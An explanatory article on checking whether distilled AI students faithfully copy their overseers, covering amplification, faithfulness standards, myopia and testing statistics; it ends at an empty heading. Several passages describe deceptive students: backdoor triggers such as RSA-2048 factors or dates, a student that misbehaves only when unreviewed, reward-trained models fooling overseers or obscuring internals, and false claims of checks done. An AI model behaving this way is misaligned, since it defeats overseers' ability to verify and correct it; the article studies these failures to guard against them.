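# Using interpretability to verify that a distilled agent faithfully reproduces its overseer's behaviour

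## What distillation is and why the copy has to be checked

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another model or of a slower and more expensive process. The overseer is the person or system the student is trained to imitate, usually called the teacher when it is a neural network. Developers distil models to get a copy that runs faster or costs less, or to combine the skills of several models in one. Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained network, in terms that people can follow and test. Using it to verify a distilled agent means looking inside the student for evidence that it will act as its overseer would, including in situations nobody has tried.

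A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The classical method of distillation, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace to work of 2015, uses all of those probabilities and not only the token that the teacher happened to write. If the teacher gives "bridge" 70% and "tunnel" 25%, the student learns both figures. At each position it minimises

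loss = −Σ q(a) log p(a)

where the sum runs over every token a, q(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and p(a) is the student's. This loss equals the entropy of q, which the student cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student, a measure of mismatch that reaches zero only when the two distributions agree. A developer who can see only the teacher's text trains the student on the text alone and loses the information about near misses.

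A student that learns from its teacher's text runs into trouble when it works alone, because it then continues from its own text, including mistakes that never appeared in the teacher's examples. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result in which an imitation error of size ε can build up to a total error of order εT² over T steps, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the total error. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher supplies its probabilities at each point the student reaches.

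Several developers now finish their models by distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts for fields such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), and then distilling more than ten of them into one student. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two, an expert in reasoning and agentic tasks and an "alignment expert" for helpfulness, safety and conversation, with a single teacher scoring each piece of the student's text. Part of Beam's safety training therefore reaches the final model as a copy. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* estimates that distilling what a model learned by reinforcement learning back into its base model, the version from before that training, costs a very small fraction of the original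 run.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

The most ambitious plan for distillation comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wanted to train models on tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge unaided. In this plan, a person H answers questions with access to a model M, a procedure that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls Amp(M).

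1. H receives a question, splits it into smaller questions and puts those to M.
2. H combines M's answers into an answer to the original question. This is the amplification: H with M can do more than either alone.
3. A developer trains M to give the combined answer directly, without H and without the intermediate steps. This is the distillation.
4. The new M replaces the old one as H's assistant, which makes the overseer stronger, and the next round begins.

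At the start M produces noise and H ignores it, so Amp(M) is just H. Once M has learned the easy answers, H can use them to reach slightly harder ones, which M then learns.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the loop on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph of 64 points. The model learned all five almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of solved examples. The result is weak evidence about people, because H was replaced by a hand-written algorithm that never broke one up badly.

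*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, compares the loop to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a search through possible moves amplified a neural network and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calculates that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,960 such rounds, and suggests an equivalent for language models in which one model reasons at length and a new one is trained to give the final answer without the reasoning. But a game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which corrects the system from outside the loop. Christiano and colleagues stress that their scheme has no such external objective. Only the way H combines the pieces defines a good answer, so nothing outside the loop can correct a bad copy.

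If training were perfect and went on for ever, M would answer every question exactly as H would with M's help. Substituting this description into itself repeatedly removes the model and leaves H consulting copies of H, who consult further copies without end. Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If each person asks ten subquestions, the three levels below the top hold 1,110 people. Hubinger notes that reaching the limit would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so HCH serves as a definition of what the student should approximate. HCH is appealing because people do all the thinking in it, and developers have some say over what those people do. But even sensible people may each see only a fragment of a problem and together reach a conclusion that none of them understands. Some problems may also be impossible to break into pieces.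 These would be faults in the overseer, and checking the student against the overseer cannot find them.

### Demonstrations and rewards

An overseer can train a student with demonstrations, where the student learns to produce the same answers as the overseer, or with rewards, where the overseer scores the student's actions and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The literature often calls the score approval when it reflects how good the overseer judges the action itself to be. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes this narrow use of rewards from a broad one, in which the student is rewarded for the eventual consequences of its actions. The scheme relies on the narrow kind because a student rewarded for consequences can find strategies that no overseer would have chosen.

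Christiano and colleagues used demonstrations in their experiments but expected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified overseer. The choice matters a lot for checking the copy, because imitation provides a reference answer for every training input, while a reward function provides only a number, which can be the same for two very different actions. Their paper gives the example of a system trained on user satisfaction, which might maintain fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

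The training code does not always show whether a student is learning from imitation or from reward. As *DeepSeek-V4* explains, earlier projects often fed the ratio between the teacher's and the student's probabilities into reinforcement-learning software as if it were a reward. The student was still imitating, because the number came from the teacher's distribution rather than from a judgement of the result. *Motif 3* (2026) separates the two more clearly. Its developers trained six specialist teachers by reinforcement learning, then switched off all automatic grading while a single student learned from seven specialists. Such a student never trains on the reward during distillation, but it can still pick up habits that the reward produced in its teachers, such as cheating on a badly written test, because the teachers demonstrate them.

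### An error over three rounds

Suppose a city is choosing between railway plans, and H is careful but short of time. In the first round, a model M₁ learns to reproduce H's cost estimates. It does this well, except that it omits tunnel maintenance, because few training examples included tunnels. In the second round, H compares whole plans, asking M₁ for the costs of each and adding them up. The overseer is now Amp(M₁), and its comparisons are biased towards plans with tunnels.

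M₂ trains on these comparisons, so leaving out maintenance now counts as correct. A version of M₂ that accounted for maintenance would match its overseer less closely and score worse. In the third round, H asks M₂ which plans belong in a ten-year programme, and M₃ learns to recommend a programme full of tunnels. M₃ may agree with Amp(M₂) on every question and still disagree with what H would have decided on correct figures, so the result of a faithfulness check depends on whether M₃ is compared with Amp(M₂) or with H using correct figures.

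Scattered mistakes can also build up. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of a model that misbehaves 1% of the time. If an answer combines ten of the model's decisions and any one failure spoils it, the answer fails 9.6% of the time. To apply the same calculation to the railway example, suppose that H makes ten calls each round and that each new copy adds a 1% failure rate of its own. M₂ then fails in about 10.5% of cases, and Amp(M₂), which M₃ has to reproduce, fails in about 67%.

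This arithmetic is deliberately harsh because it assumes that failures are independent and that H never notices one. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the stand-in for H returned a question mark whenever the answers it received were inconsistent or inconclusive, and at each further level of difficulty the amplified system was only slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down. Voting also reduces failures. If three independent copies each fail 1% of the time, a majority of them fails about 0.03% of the time. But voting can't restore the missing tunnel maintenance, since every copy of M₁ leaves it out. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* lists hard-to-control errors that amplification makes worse as one of the obstacles that might defeat his approach.

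Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested how traits carry through repeated copying in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave language models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and misanthropy, and trained each generation on text from the one before. Under plain imitation, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. When the models learned from free-form documents, a trait grew markedly in only 12 of 270 runs. Traits grew reliably only when training rewarded the model for preferring its predecessor's outputs and continued from the previous generation's weights. Restarting from the original model each time mostly removed the growth. The experiments did not involve H or combine answers, so they test only the distillation half of the loop, not amplification. The results are mildly reassuring about runaway growth but less so about inheritance, because one trait held steady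 for at least twenty generations, and a student that keeps a flaw passes it to the next overseer.

### What training leaves open

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* requires the student to behave as the overseer would have, without acquiring aims of its own or losing anything important that the overseer values. Training does not measure whether the student meets this requirement, because the loss or reward is computed from outputs on the training inputs. Two networks that produce the same outputs on those inputs get the same loss or reward, even if they compute the outputs differently.

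In one of the artificial tasks, the model sees a shuffling rule for 64 items and must say where an item ends up after the rule is applied k times, with k below 64. The overseer halves the problem. To find the position after 20 steps, it finds the position after 10 and then goes 10 further. A student could do the same, but it could also follow the item one step at a time, or notice that the item returns to its starting place every seven steps and use only the remainder of k divided by 7. All three methods give the same answers throughout the training range, so nothing in the training data would show whether one of them fails at k = 100.

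Christiano and colleagues expected this divergence and wanted it. They write that the procedure a student learns generally won't mirror the overseer's decomposition, and that the student may treat a problem as a whole where the overseer broke it into parts. Distillation would save very little if the student had to rebuild the entire tree of consultations internally. A checker therefore can't simply require the student to work the way the overseer does. Redwood Research raises the opposite possibility, that a teacher's outputs carry so much information about the teacher that the student ends up with a similar internal structure and similar safety properties, including bad ones, even when no single example looks wrong. Song and Zheng mention a third outcome, in which a student closely imitates the style of a teacher's answers but lacks the competence behind them. The student's outputs could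 look right in any of these three cases.

### Terms for the inside of a network

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. A large language model typically has thousands of them per token at every layer. Anyone who has the model can record them all exactly, but working out what they mean is difficult.

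A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something recognisable, such as the text being in French or a railway plan including a tunnel. Single neurons seldom correspond neatly to single features, because networks appear to store more features than they have neurons by letting the patterns overlap. Researchers therefore often train a second, simpler network to break the activations down into a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once.

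A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular computation. Many language models have one for repeating names. An early component records, at each token, which token came before it. A later component uses these records to find where the current token appeared earlier, and copies the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Marta Quell", the model can then follow a second "Marta" with "Quell". In the railway student, the circuit of interest would be whatever components connect a tunnel's length to its estimated cost.

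A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher records activations for inputs with known labels, such as plans with and without tunnels, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that tells the two groups apart. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe on M₁ might detect tunnels almost perfectly even though M₁'s cost estimates leave out their upkeep. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

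## Deciding what counts as a faithful copy

Before a checker changes any activations, somebody has to decide what the student should share with its overseer. Matching answers may be enough for some purposes, while for others the student should also reason the same way or pursue the same goal. A small example shows how a student can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

A city buys equipment by comparing two bids at a time. The overseer takes the cheaper bid unless it lacks a safety certificate, in which case the dearer one wins. Three students each learn from 10,000 of these decisions:

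- Student A checks the cheaper bid for a certificate, as the overseer does.
- Student B checks whether the city has hired the cheaper firm before, and ignores the certificate.
- Student C predicts which bid a reviewer will approve, and takes that one.

In 9,900 of the training cases, the cheaper firm is either both familiar and certified or neither, so B makes the overseer's choice. In the other 100 cases B makes the opposite choice, so it agrees with the overseer 99% of the time. A reviewer checks every training case and approves only the overseer's choice, so A and C both agree with the overseer 100% of the time.

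### Five standards

In the definitions below, x is a case, O(x) is the overseer's decision in that case and S(x) is the student's.

1. Training agreement: the student matches the overseer on average over the training cases. Pr[S(x) = O(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, where x comes from the training data and ε is the error rate that the checker will tolerate.
2. Deployment agreement: the formula is the same, but x comes from the cases that the student meets once people use it.
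3. Acceptability: for every possible x, S(x) belongs to K(x), the set of decisions that the overseer would not judge catastrophic.
4. Same steps: the student reaches its decision through the overseer's intermediate results. If the overseer works out quantities o₁(x), o₂(x) and so on, the student's activations must encode each of them for every x. Changing an encoded value must also change the student's decision in the way that changing the quantity would change the overseer's, which researchers can test with interchange interventions (swapping activations between inputs).
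5. Same aim: the student picks the decision that best serves the overseer's goals, as far as the student can tell. S(x) is the decision a that maximises E[U(x, a)], where U measures how well a decision serves those goals and the expectation uses the student's own beliefs.

Exact equality is a suitable test when the student chooses between two bids. For a student that writes text, a checker would instead need a measure of distance, such as the KL divergence between the student's token probabilities and the overseer's.

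### Which standards imply which

Agreement in training carries over to deployment only to the extent that the cases stay similar. Suppose new firms enter the market, and familiarity and certification now coincide in only 60% of cases. B's agreement falls from 99% to 60%, although B has not changed. In general, if no kind of case is more than r times as common in deployment as in training, the disagreement rate can grow by at most a factor of r. Here the mismatched cases rose from 1% to 40%, so r is 40 and B's disagreement rate grew by the full factor. If deployment includes a kind of case that never came up in training, r is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) working rule for this problem is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

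Acceptability is a weaker requirement than agreement in one respect, because it tolerates mistakes. Hubinger's post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* counts both an honest mistake and a failure to do anything interesting as acceptable. A student that refused to choose between bids would always be acceptable, even though it never agreed with the overseer. But acceptability must hold in every case, so even excellent average agreement can't establish it.

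The post illustrates this with RSA-2048, a large number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A student could behave well unless its input contains those two primes. Testers can't write such an input without factoring the number, but the student can recognise one with a single multiplication. Somebody may well publish the factors one day, and the student would then misbehave despite having passed every test. The date could serve as a simpler trigger, since a student can infer from text written after the training period that training is over.

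Failures can also be rare without any trigger. The same post considers a student with a fixed but unknown chance of failing on each case, where every chance from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. After m acceptable cases in a row, the probability of at least one unacceptable decision in the next n is n/(m + n + 1). After 10,000 acceptable training cases, the student has about a 1% risk of failing at least once in the next 100 cases and about a 50% risk in the next 10,000. These figures hold only if training and deployment cases come from the same source, and a student that waits for a trigger violates that assumption.

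Having the same steps is the most demanding of the five criteria. If the student's steps match the overseer's throughout the computation, including the final decision, the student must agree with the overseer in every case. It then also reproduces the overseer's faults, so it is acceptable only if the overseer is. Even perfect agreement doesn't imply the same steps. In the shuffling task from Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a student that follows an item one move at a time gives the same answers as an overseer that repeatedly halves the problem.

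An agent can have a different aim from its overseer even when its record shows no errors. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger distinguishes the loss function, on which developers train a model, from the objective that the model learns to follow internally. For C the two differed, but this didn't show in training because choosing as the overseer would always won approval. Suppose that reviewers look at only four-fifths of the later cases, and that C takes the cheaper bid whenever it expects no review. If half of those cheaper bids lack a certificate, C disagrees with the overseer in 10% of all cases. That is a much lower rate than B's, but all of C's errors are in cases that nobody reviews.

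A student can also share the overseer's aim and still do worse than C, for instance because it misreads a fifth of the scanned certificates. A shared aim also doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a student that searches for a policy, or trains one, to do part of its work. The resulting policy may not have the right aim even if the student does.

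Christiano's definition of acceptability combines two of the standards. Developers can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard problem much harder. *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2019) adds that an overseer with AI help must be able to verify the property without too much difficulty, and that training must be able to find a model that has it.

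Even a checker who cares only about acceptability has reason to examine the student's steps and aims when verifying it. As evhub argues, a checker can verify a property of behaviour only by testing every input, but can verify a property of the mechanism by inspecting the model. If every route to A's decision passes through the certificate, the checker doesn't have to list all the bids A might see. But to establish that, the checker has to rule out routes that bypass the certificate, not just find one that uses it.

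### What to compare a rewarded student with

When the overseer only scores the student's decisions, the training data contain no O(x), so the checker has to choose what to compare the student with. One option is O(x), what the overseer would have done. Another is the action the overseer would approve of most on reflection, with enough time and information, which maximises a score R\*(x, a) that nobody has given. The third is the action that maximises R(x, a), the approval the overseer actually gives.

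Suppose the cheaper bid comes from abroad, with a foreign certificate that the overseer has never seen. The overseer would choose the more expensive bid. After an afternoon reading the foreign rules, the overseer would approve the cheaper one, because the foreign certificate is equivalent to the familiar one. A student that maximises actual approval might instead attach a reassuring note to a bid with no certificate, if hurried reviewers tend to accept such notes.

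Reward training pushes the student towards the approval actually given. According to Hubinger, if training went on for ever, imitation would lead to HCH, the tree that contains only people, while approval would lead to a tree in which people alternate with models, each trained to maximise the approval of a person who consults it. He thinks it would be difficult to guarantee anything about the second tree, because training directly rewards each model for fooling the person who consults it. If the score also depends on an inspection of the model's internals, the model has an incentive to make those internals hard to read. Researchers have planted aims of this kind in reward-trained models to see whether inspectors can find them.

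Approval also has an advantage, because people often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have produced. A student trained on approval may come up with arguments that no person would have thought of, so a checker can't treat every departure from O(x) as a fault in such a student. But people may take years to discover that an idea is bad, and until then they score it as highly as a good one.

Hubinger mentions a way to turn approval back into imitation. Before seeing the student's answer, the person decides what they would have done. They then score the answer by its distance from that decision. This gives the checker O(x) again, but the person has to do nearly as much work as a demonstrator.

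### Myopia

C's errors are hard to find by searching for deception, since a student that deceives its overseer may also disguise the relevant computations. Hubinger therefore suggested looking for a different property that would rule deception out and be easier to confirm. He calls it myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by how close it comes to a fixed standard, such as the answer HCH would give. A non-myopic model chooses its output for its consequences. As formulas:

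myopic: S(x) minimises d(a, O(x)), using the student's best estimate of O(x)

non-myopic: S(x) maximises E[V | a], where V is the value the student places on what happens later

Here d measures the distance between two answers. Myopia matters even for a student that has learned only to imitate. In amplification, the model M trains to predict what the person H produces with M's help. evhub points out that a non-myopic M could output a blank string whenever H asks for assistance. H would then have to answer alone, which would make H's answers easier to predict and reduce M's future errors. M would copy the overseer more accurately, but the overseer would be less capable without M's help. A myopic M would give its best answer to the current question, because later predictions play no part in its choice.

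The argument that myopia rules out deception is that a student has a reason to deceive its overseer only if it gains by cooperating now and defecting later. A myopic student, which compares each answer with a fixed standard and ignores everything that follows, has no later gain to weigh.

Confirming this would mean finding a boundary inside the student that its search for better answers doesn't cross. evhub compares the boundary to a stop gradient, which prevents optimisation from passing through part of a computation. Ordinary agents may already have such boundaries. For example, an agent that cares about the world revises its beliefs to fit the world, but doesn't change the world to make its beliefs true. A checker could in principle find such a boundary by inspecting the student, whereas ruling out deception means showing that it is absent on every input the student might meet. evhub offers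 no experiment in support, and the argument depends on the student's search being organised clearly enough for a checker to see the boundary.

Several readers of the post thought that myopia was the wrong property. Abram Demski objected that a system with a one-second horizon would consume all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the next half. This is a strong objection to a short time horizon but a weaker one to Hubinger's definition, which gives consequences no weight over any period. Demski later allowed that something subtle was going on with the word. Alexander Turner preferred to verify that a model penalises itself for gaining power, because he saw the incentive to gain power as the source of deception. Hubinger replied that this might suit other training schemes, but that in amplification myopia makes the student more capable, as the blank string example illustrates.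 He also conceded that without a guarantee from inspection, a capable model might only pretend to be myopic.

Real myopia wouldn't be enough to make a student faithful. B is myopic, and so is a version of C that maximises approval for the present decision without considering the next, because approval of a single decision can also serve as a fixed standard. evhub therefore wants to combine myopia with a training target that people already trust and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the student fail and train it on them.

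### Students that compress or see less

Hubinger notes that a student must compress what its overseer does to be affordable, and that this compression may make it more capable than the overseer. A literal requirement that the student follow the same steps as its overseer would therefore rule out the students that developers most want.

A looser version is still useful. The checker names the intermediate results that matter and leaves the rest to the student. For the bids, these results could be the price comparison and the status of the certificate. The student may read each certificate once even if the overseer reads it three times. The checker has to judge which results to list and can miss something. A student could compute both results correctly and also favour firms from the mayor's district, so the checker also has to look for other influences on the decision.

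The overseer may also know things that the student can't. Suppose the overseer phones the issuing office before accepting a certificate, and the office has withdrawn 10% of them. The student sees only the document, which looks the same either way. On these bids no student can agree with the overseer more than 90% of the time, and it gets there only by accepting every certificate. In general, if z is what the student sees, its agreement can't exceed the average over z of

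max over a of Pr[O(x) = a | z]

When an overseer accepts 90% of the time and rejects 10%, a student that fully minimises the usual distillation loss learns the same probabilities. If the student then samples its decisions from them, it agrees with the overseer 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. This kind of disagreement is weak evidence about whether the student's reasoning or aim is faithful.

A fairer test compares the student with what the overseer would decide from z alone. But an overseer without a telephone might well refuse to decide, and the training data contain no refusals because the overseer always had a telephone. If the demonstrations include written reasons, the student may even learn to write that it has phoned the office, which would closely match the overseer's text but always be false.

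### Whether training can produce a faithful imitation

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that any affordable training would produce a copy good enough for Christiano's plan. Christiano's replies appear between the paragraphs of the criticism. Yudkowsky's main interest in the plan is the idea of exact imitation. If a student copies a good person exactly, its outputs have the same properties the person's outputs would have had, and no others.

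Training an agent on results does not ensure that it does only what was intended. Yudkowsky calls this the X-and-only-X problem and illustrates it with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A developer can easily check that the program solves cubes, and can reward it for using few moves. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would avoid the problem, because the honest programmer would not write the extra code.

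Real students don't copy their teachers exactly, and Yudkowsky mainly asks how quickly the assurance fades as the copy gets worse. He thinks it depends on how the difference is measured. A student that is exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less clever would probably still write clean programs. If the student's output is only guaranteed to be numerically close to Christiano's, a clever adversary could hide a lot in the small difference. A guarantee that no person can tell the two apart doesn't rule out harm that people can't detect. A low KL divergence is a guarantee of numerical closeness. It limits how often the student can depart from its teacher on the inputs measured, but not how bad a rare departure can be.

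He also argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A system able to imitate people that closely would have to be very powerful, and developers would need a reason to trust it before they could begin the plan.

One earlier idea for getting that trust was to train about a million diverse predictors and remove the unfaithful ones by comparing their predictions with what people actually do. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that removing each bad predictor might take 14 million comparisons, each requiring a day of somebody's thinking. Christiano guessed that a small fixed number per predictor would be enough. But he had become pessimistic about large ensembles and more hopeful about verification and transparency (here, examining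 a model's internal computations). The sampling problem is also milder for many of today's students because their teachers are networks, so developers can read the teacher's probability for every token directly, though only on the inputs they try.

The two agreed on the central point. Christiano accepted that perfect imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he didn't consider it plausible and denied that his approach relied on it. He proposed using informed oversight and reliability instead. In informed oversight, an overseer smarter than the student also gets some insight into the student's thinking, for example from a model that shares the student's weights and explains the student's actions. Such an overseer should be able to tell when an action serves a hidden purpose. Reliability means identifying the situations in which a student is likely to do serious harm, or understanding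 its internals well enough to see why it won't. Christiano said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

### Excluding malign failures

Christiano's replies set a lower standard for the copy. He expects imperfect imitations to make mistakes "all over the place" and wants to ensure that a student doesn't become dangerous just because it is much less capable than the overseer. He distinguishes benign failures, in which a model isn't good enough at its task, from malign ones, in which it uses its abilities to bring about a harmful result. B's errors are benign because B has only learned the wrong cue. C's failure would be malign if it used its knowledge of the reviewers to get uncertified bids past them.

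The line between innocent and malicious errors isn't always sharp. Suppose a model predicts a person's preferences and then searches every available strategy for the one that best satisfies its prediction. Even if the prediction contains only an innocent error, the search will exploit it with all the model's skill, and the result can be as bad as if the model had meant harm.

Avoiding catastrophe looks more achievable than faithful imitation for two reasons. A student that has to match its overseer everywhere must learn every detail of a complicated boundary between right and wrong decisions, whereas one that only has to avoid catastrophe can keep a wide margin. Malign failures may also be easier to detect by inspecting the model's internals. Christiano argues that a model becomes skilled at something only by exercising that skill in training, so the machinery behind a skilful harmful act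 should also run on the training data, where a checker can observe it. C fits this description because it predicts the reviewer's verdict in all 10,000 training cases, even though the prediction leads to the right bid every time. Christiano warned that the argument is very subtle and easy to get wrong.

In a newsletter summary quoted beneath Yudkowsky's criticism, the researcher Rohin Shah was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if interpretability techniques are strong enough. He was much less optimistic if developers also need methods such as formal verification, which he thought unlikely to scale far enough.

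Ruling out malign failures doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour, because small mistakes can add up. If a city buys all its pressure valves through B, one purchase from a familiar but uncertified firm need not be catastrophic. But B makes the same mistake every time, and after a few thousand purchases the water system could depend on valves nobody has certified.

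## Testing the student's behaviour

The cheapest check on a student is to give it and its overseer the same inputs and compare their decisions. Developers hold these inputs out of training, since a student may simply have memorised the answers to inputs it has already seen. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured the match in two ways, both still in common use:

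agreement = (number of inputs on which teacher and student rank the same choice first) / N

average divergence = (1/N) Σ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ), with KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a))

N is the number of inputs, and qᵢ and pᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities on input i. Computing the divergence requires the overseer's probabilities, which a network outputs directly but a person doesn't.

Agreement compares only the first choices of the teacher and student. If the teacher gives two options 99% and 1% and the student gives them 51% and 49%, the two agree, but a student that samples from its probabilities will pick the other option almost half the time. The divergence, 0.62, reflects this difference. If the teacher gives the options 51% and 49% and the student gives them 49% and 51%, the two disagree, but the divergence is only 0.0008 and the difference hardly matters.

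Divergence can miss rare harm. Suppose that at some point in a text the teacher would write a dangerous instruction one time in a billion and the student one time in a thousand. This adds only about 0.001 to the divergence, because the formula weights each option by the teacher's probability. The reverse divergence, which weights by the student's probability, gives about 0.013, which is still easy to overlook. For comparison, distilling a model that answers questions about charts in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) reduced the average divergence per token from 0.47 to 0.23. On one question that the researchers examined token by token, the largest remaining disagreement was over wording.

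Some disagreements between student and teacher greatly affect the student's accuracy. In *SRA* (2026), researchers replaced a distilled student's next token with the teacher's wherever the two models' first choices differed. Accuracy rose from 48% to 80% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and from 76% to 87% for one with 1.7 billion, close to the teacher's 89%. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls positions where the first choices differ forks, and calls a fork blind if the teacher's first choice isn't among the student's sixteen likeliest tokens. Counting blind forks distinguishes a student that splits its probability between two good tokens from one that would almost never produce the teacher's token.

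High agreement can also arise without copying. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70%, because both are often right. The researchers therefore trained a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and checked how often it agreed with the original teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the student trained on that teacher. A checker can use the same control by training a comparison student on another competent overseer. Only agreement beyond the comparison student's level is evidence of copying.

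### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues worked mostly with image classifiers. On an easy task, recognising handwritten digits, a student of the same design as its teacher agreed with it on over 99% of test images when given enough examples. On the much harder task of sorting photographs into 100 categories, such a student stayed below 80% agreement even with the largest training set. When the teacher combined five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86%.

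When the student and teacher have the same design, lack of capacity can't explain why they disagree, since the student could match the teacher exactly by using the same weights. More data helped only a little. The main obstacle was that training got stuck. In a simplified experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images it had trained on, and on 83% after almost seventeen times as much training. Agreement came close to 100% only when the researchers mixed about three-eighths of the teacher's final weights into the student's starting point. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found agreement short of 100%, although students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation.

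Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, compared language-model students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with their teachers on 19 tasks. Small students gave the same answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher on 89% of problems in one arithmetic test and 94.5% in another, much higher than the figures for photographs. But two models that each solve 95% of the problems will agree on at least 90% without any copying, so high agreement doesn't by itself show that the students copied the teacher. Agreement was also negatively correlated with the students' performance on all six mathematics tasks, though the correlation was statistically significant on only two.

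Ramesh and colleagues also scored how much the student's written reasoning repeated runs of words from the teacher's, and found no significant link between this score and performance. They conclude that distillation may improve answers without preserving the teacher's way of reaching them. Word overlap is a crude measure of whether the student reasons like the teacher, because a student can put the teacher's argument in different words, or repeat the teacher's phrases while computing the answer some other way.

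Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody chose to observe. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, lists properties that can drift while the main score holds steady, including how confident a student is, when it refuses and which evidence it cites. Changing inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer can reveal more of this drift. Wang cites tests of this kind on distilled models of computer code, which found discrepancies in behaviour of up to 62% that didn't show up in accuracy scores. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, suggest that rare behaviour degrades most, because the training text contains few examples of it and a small student uses its limited capacity for common patterns. This is plausible, but their experiments test a repair method, not the explanation.

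A good test result also applies only to the student that was tested. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, find that training on a single sampled answer per question makes each student's outputs less varied than the teacher's, but students trained the same way still differ noticeably from one another. A developer who retrains the student therefore has to test it again.

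### What a clean record shows

Suppose the student makes no unacceptable decisions in m test cases. For the bids, the chance of at least one failure in the next n cases was n/(m + n + 1). To derive this, let θ be the student's unknown chance of behaving acceptably in any one case.

1. Before testing, every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
2. A student passes all m tests with probability θᵐ. Weighting each θ by this figure, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the density (m + 1)θᵐ.
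3. The same student gets through the next n cases with probability θⁿ. Averaging this over the density gives ∫₀¹ (m + 1)θᵐ⁺ⁿ dθ = (m + 1)/(m + n + 1), and subtracting from 1 leaves n/(m + n + 1).

After 1,000,000 clean tests, a student that goes on to handle 100,000 cases has about a 9% chance of failing at least once. To reduce the risk to 1%, the tests must outnumber the later cases by about 99 to one. Usually, the later cases outnumber the tests. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, suppose that people could closely examine tens of thousands of outputs in training but not hundreds of millions in use. With 30,000 clean tests and 300 million later outputs, the formula gives a 99.99% chance of at least one failure.

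Replacing the uniform starting point with a very different assumption gives almost the same answer. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a student that misbehaves at random, at the rate that maximises its chance of passing every test and then failing at least once in use. That chance is θᵐ(1 − θⁿ), which is largest when θⁿ = m/(m + n). The same million tests catch such a student about 61% of the time. If it passes, it fails in use with probability n/(m + n), again about 9%.

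The risk is much lower if the overseer can recover from one failure but not from two. With a uniform prior, the chance of two or more failures is n(n − 1)/((m + n)(m + n + 1)), or about 0.8% in the example. For some students, adding a way to undo mistakes may reduce the risk more than running another million tests.

All of these figures assume that the same θ applies in testing and in use. Suppose that 1% of the 100,000 later cases are of a kind the tests never included. The student has a separate, unknown chance of behaving acceptably in those 1,000 cases, and it has never been tested on that kind, so m is 0 and the formula gives a 99.9% chance of at least one failure. This is too pessimistic for many students, since one that has handled a million cases will often handle a new kind too. But confidence that it will do so has to come from a belief about how the student generalises, not from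 the number of clean tests. Hubinger points out that the assumption seems to require that there be no detectable difference between testing and use.

### Searching for failures

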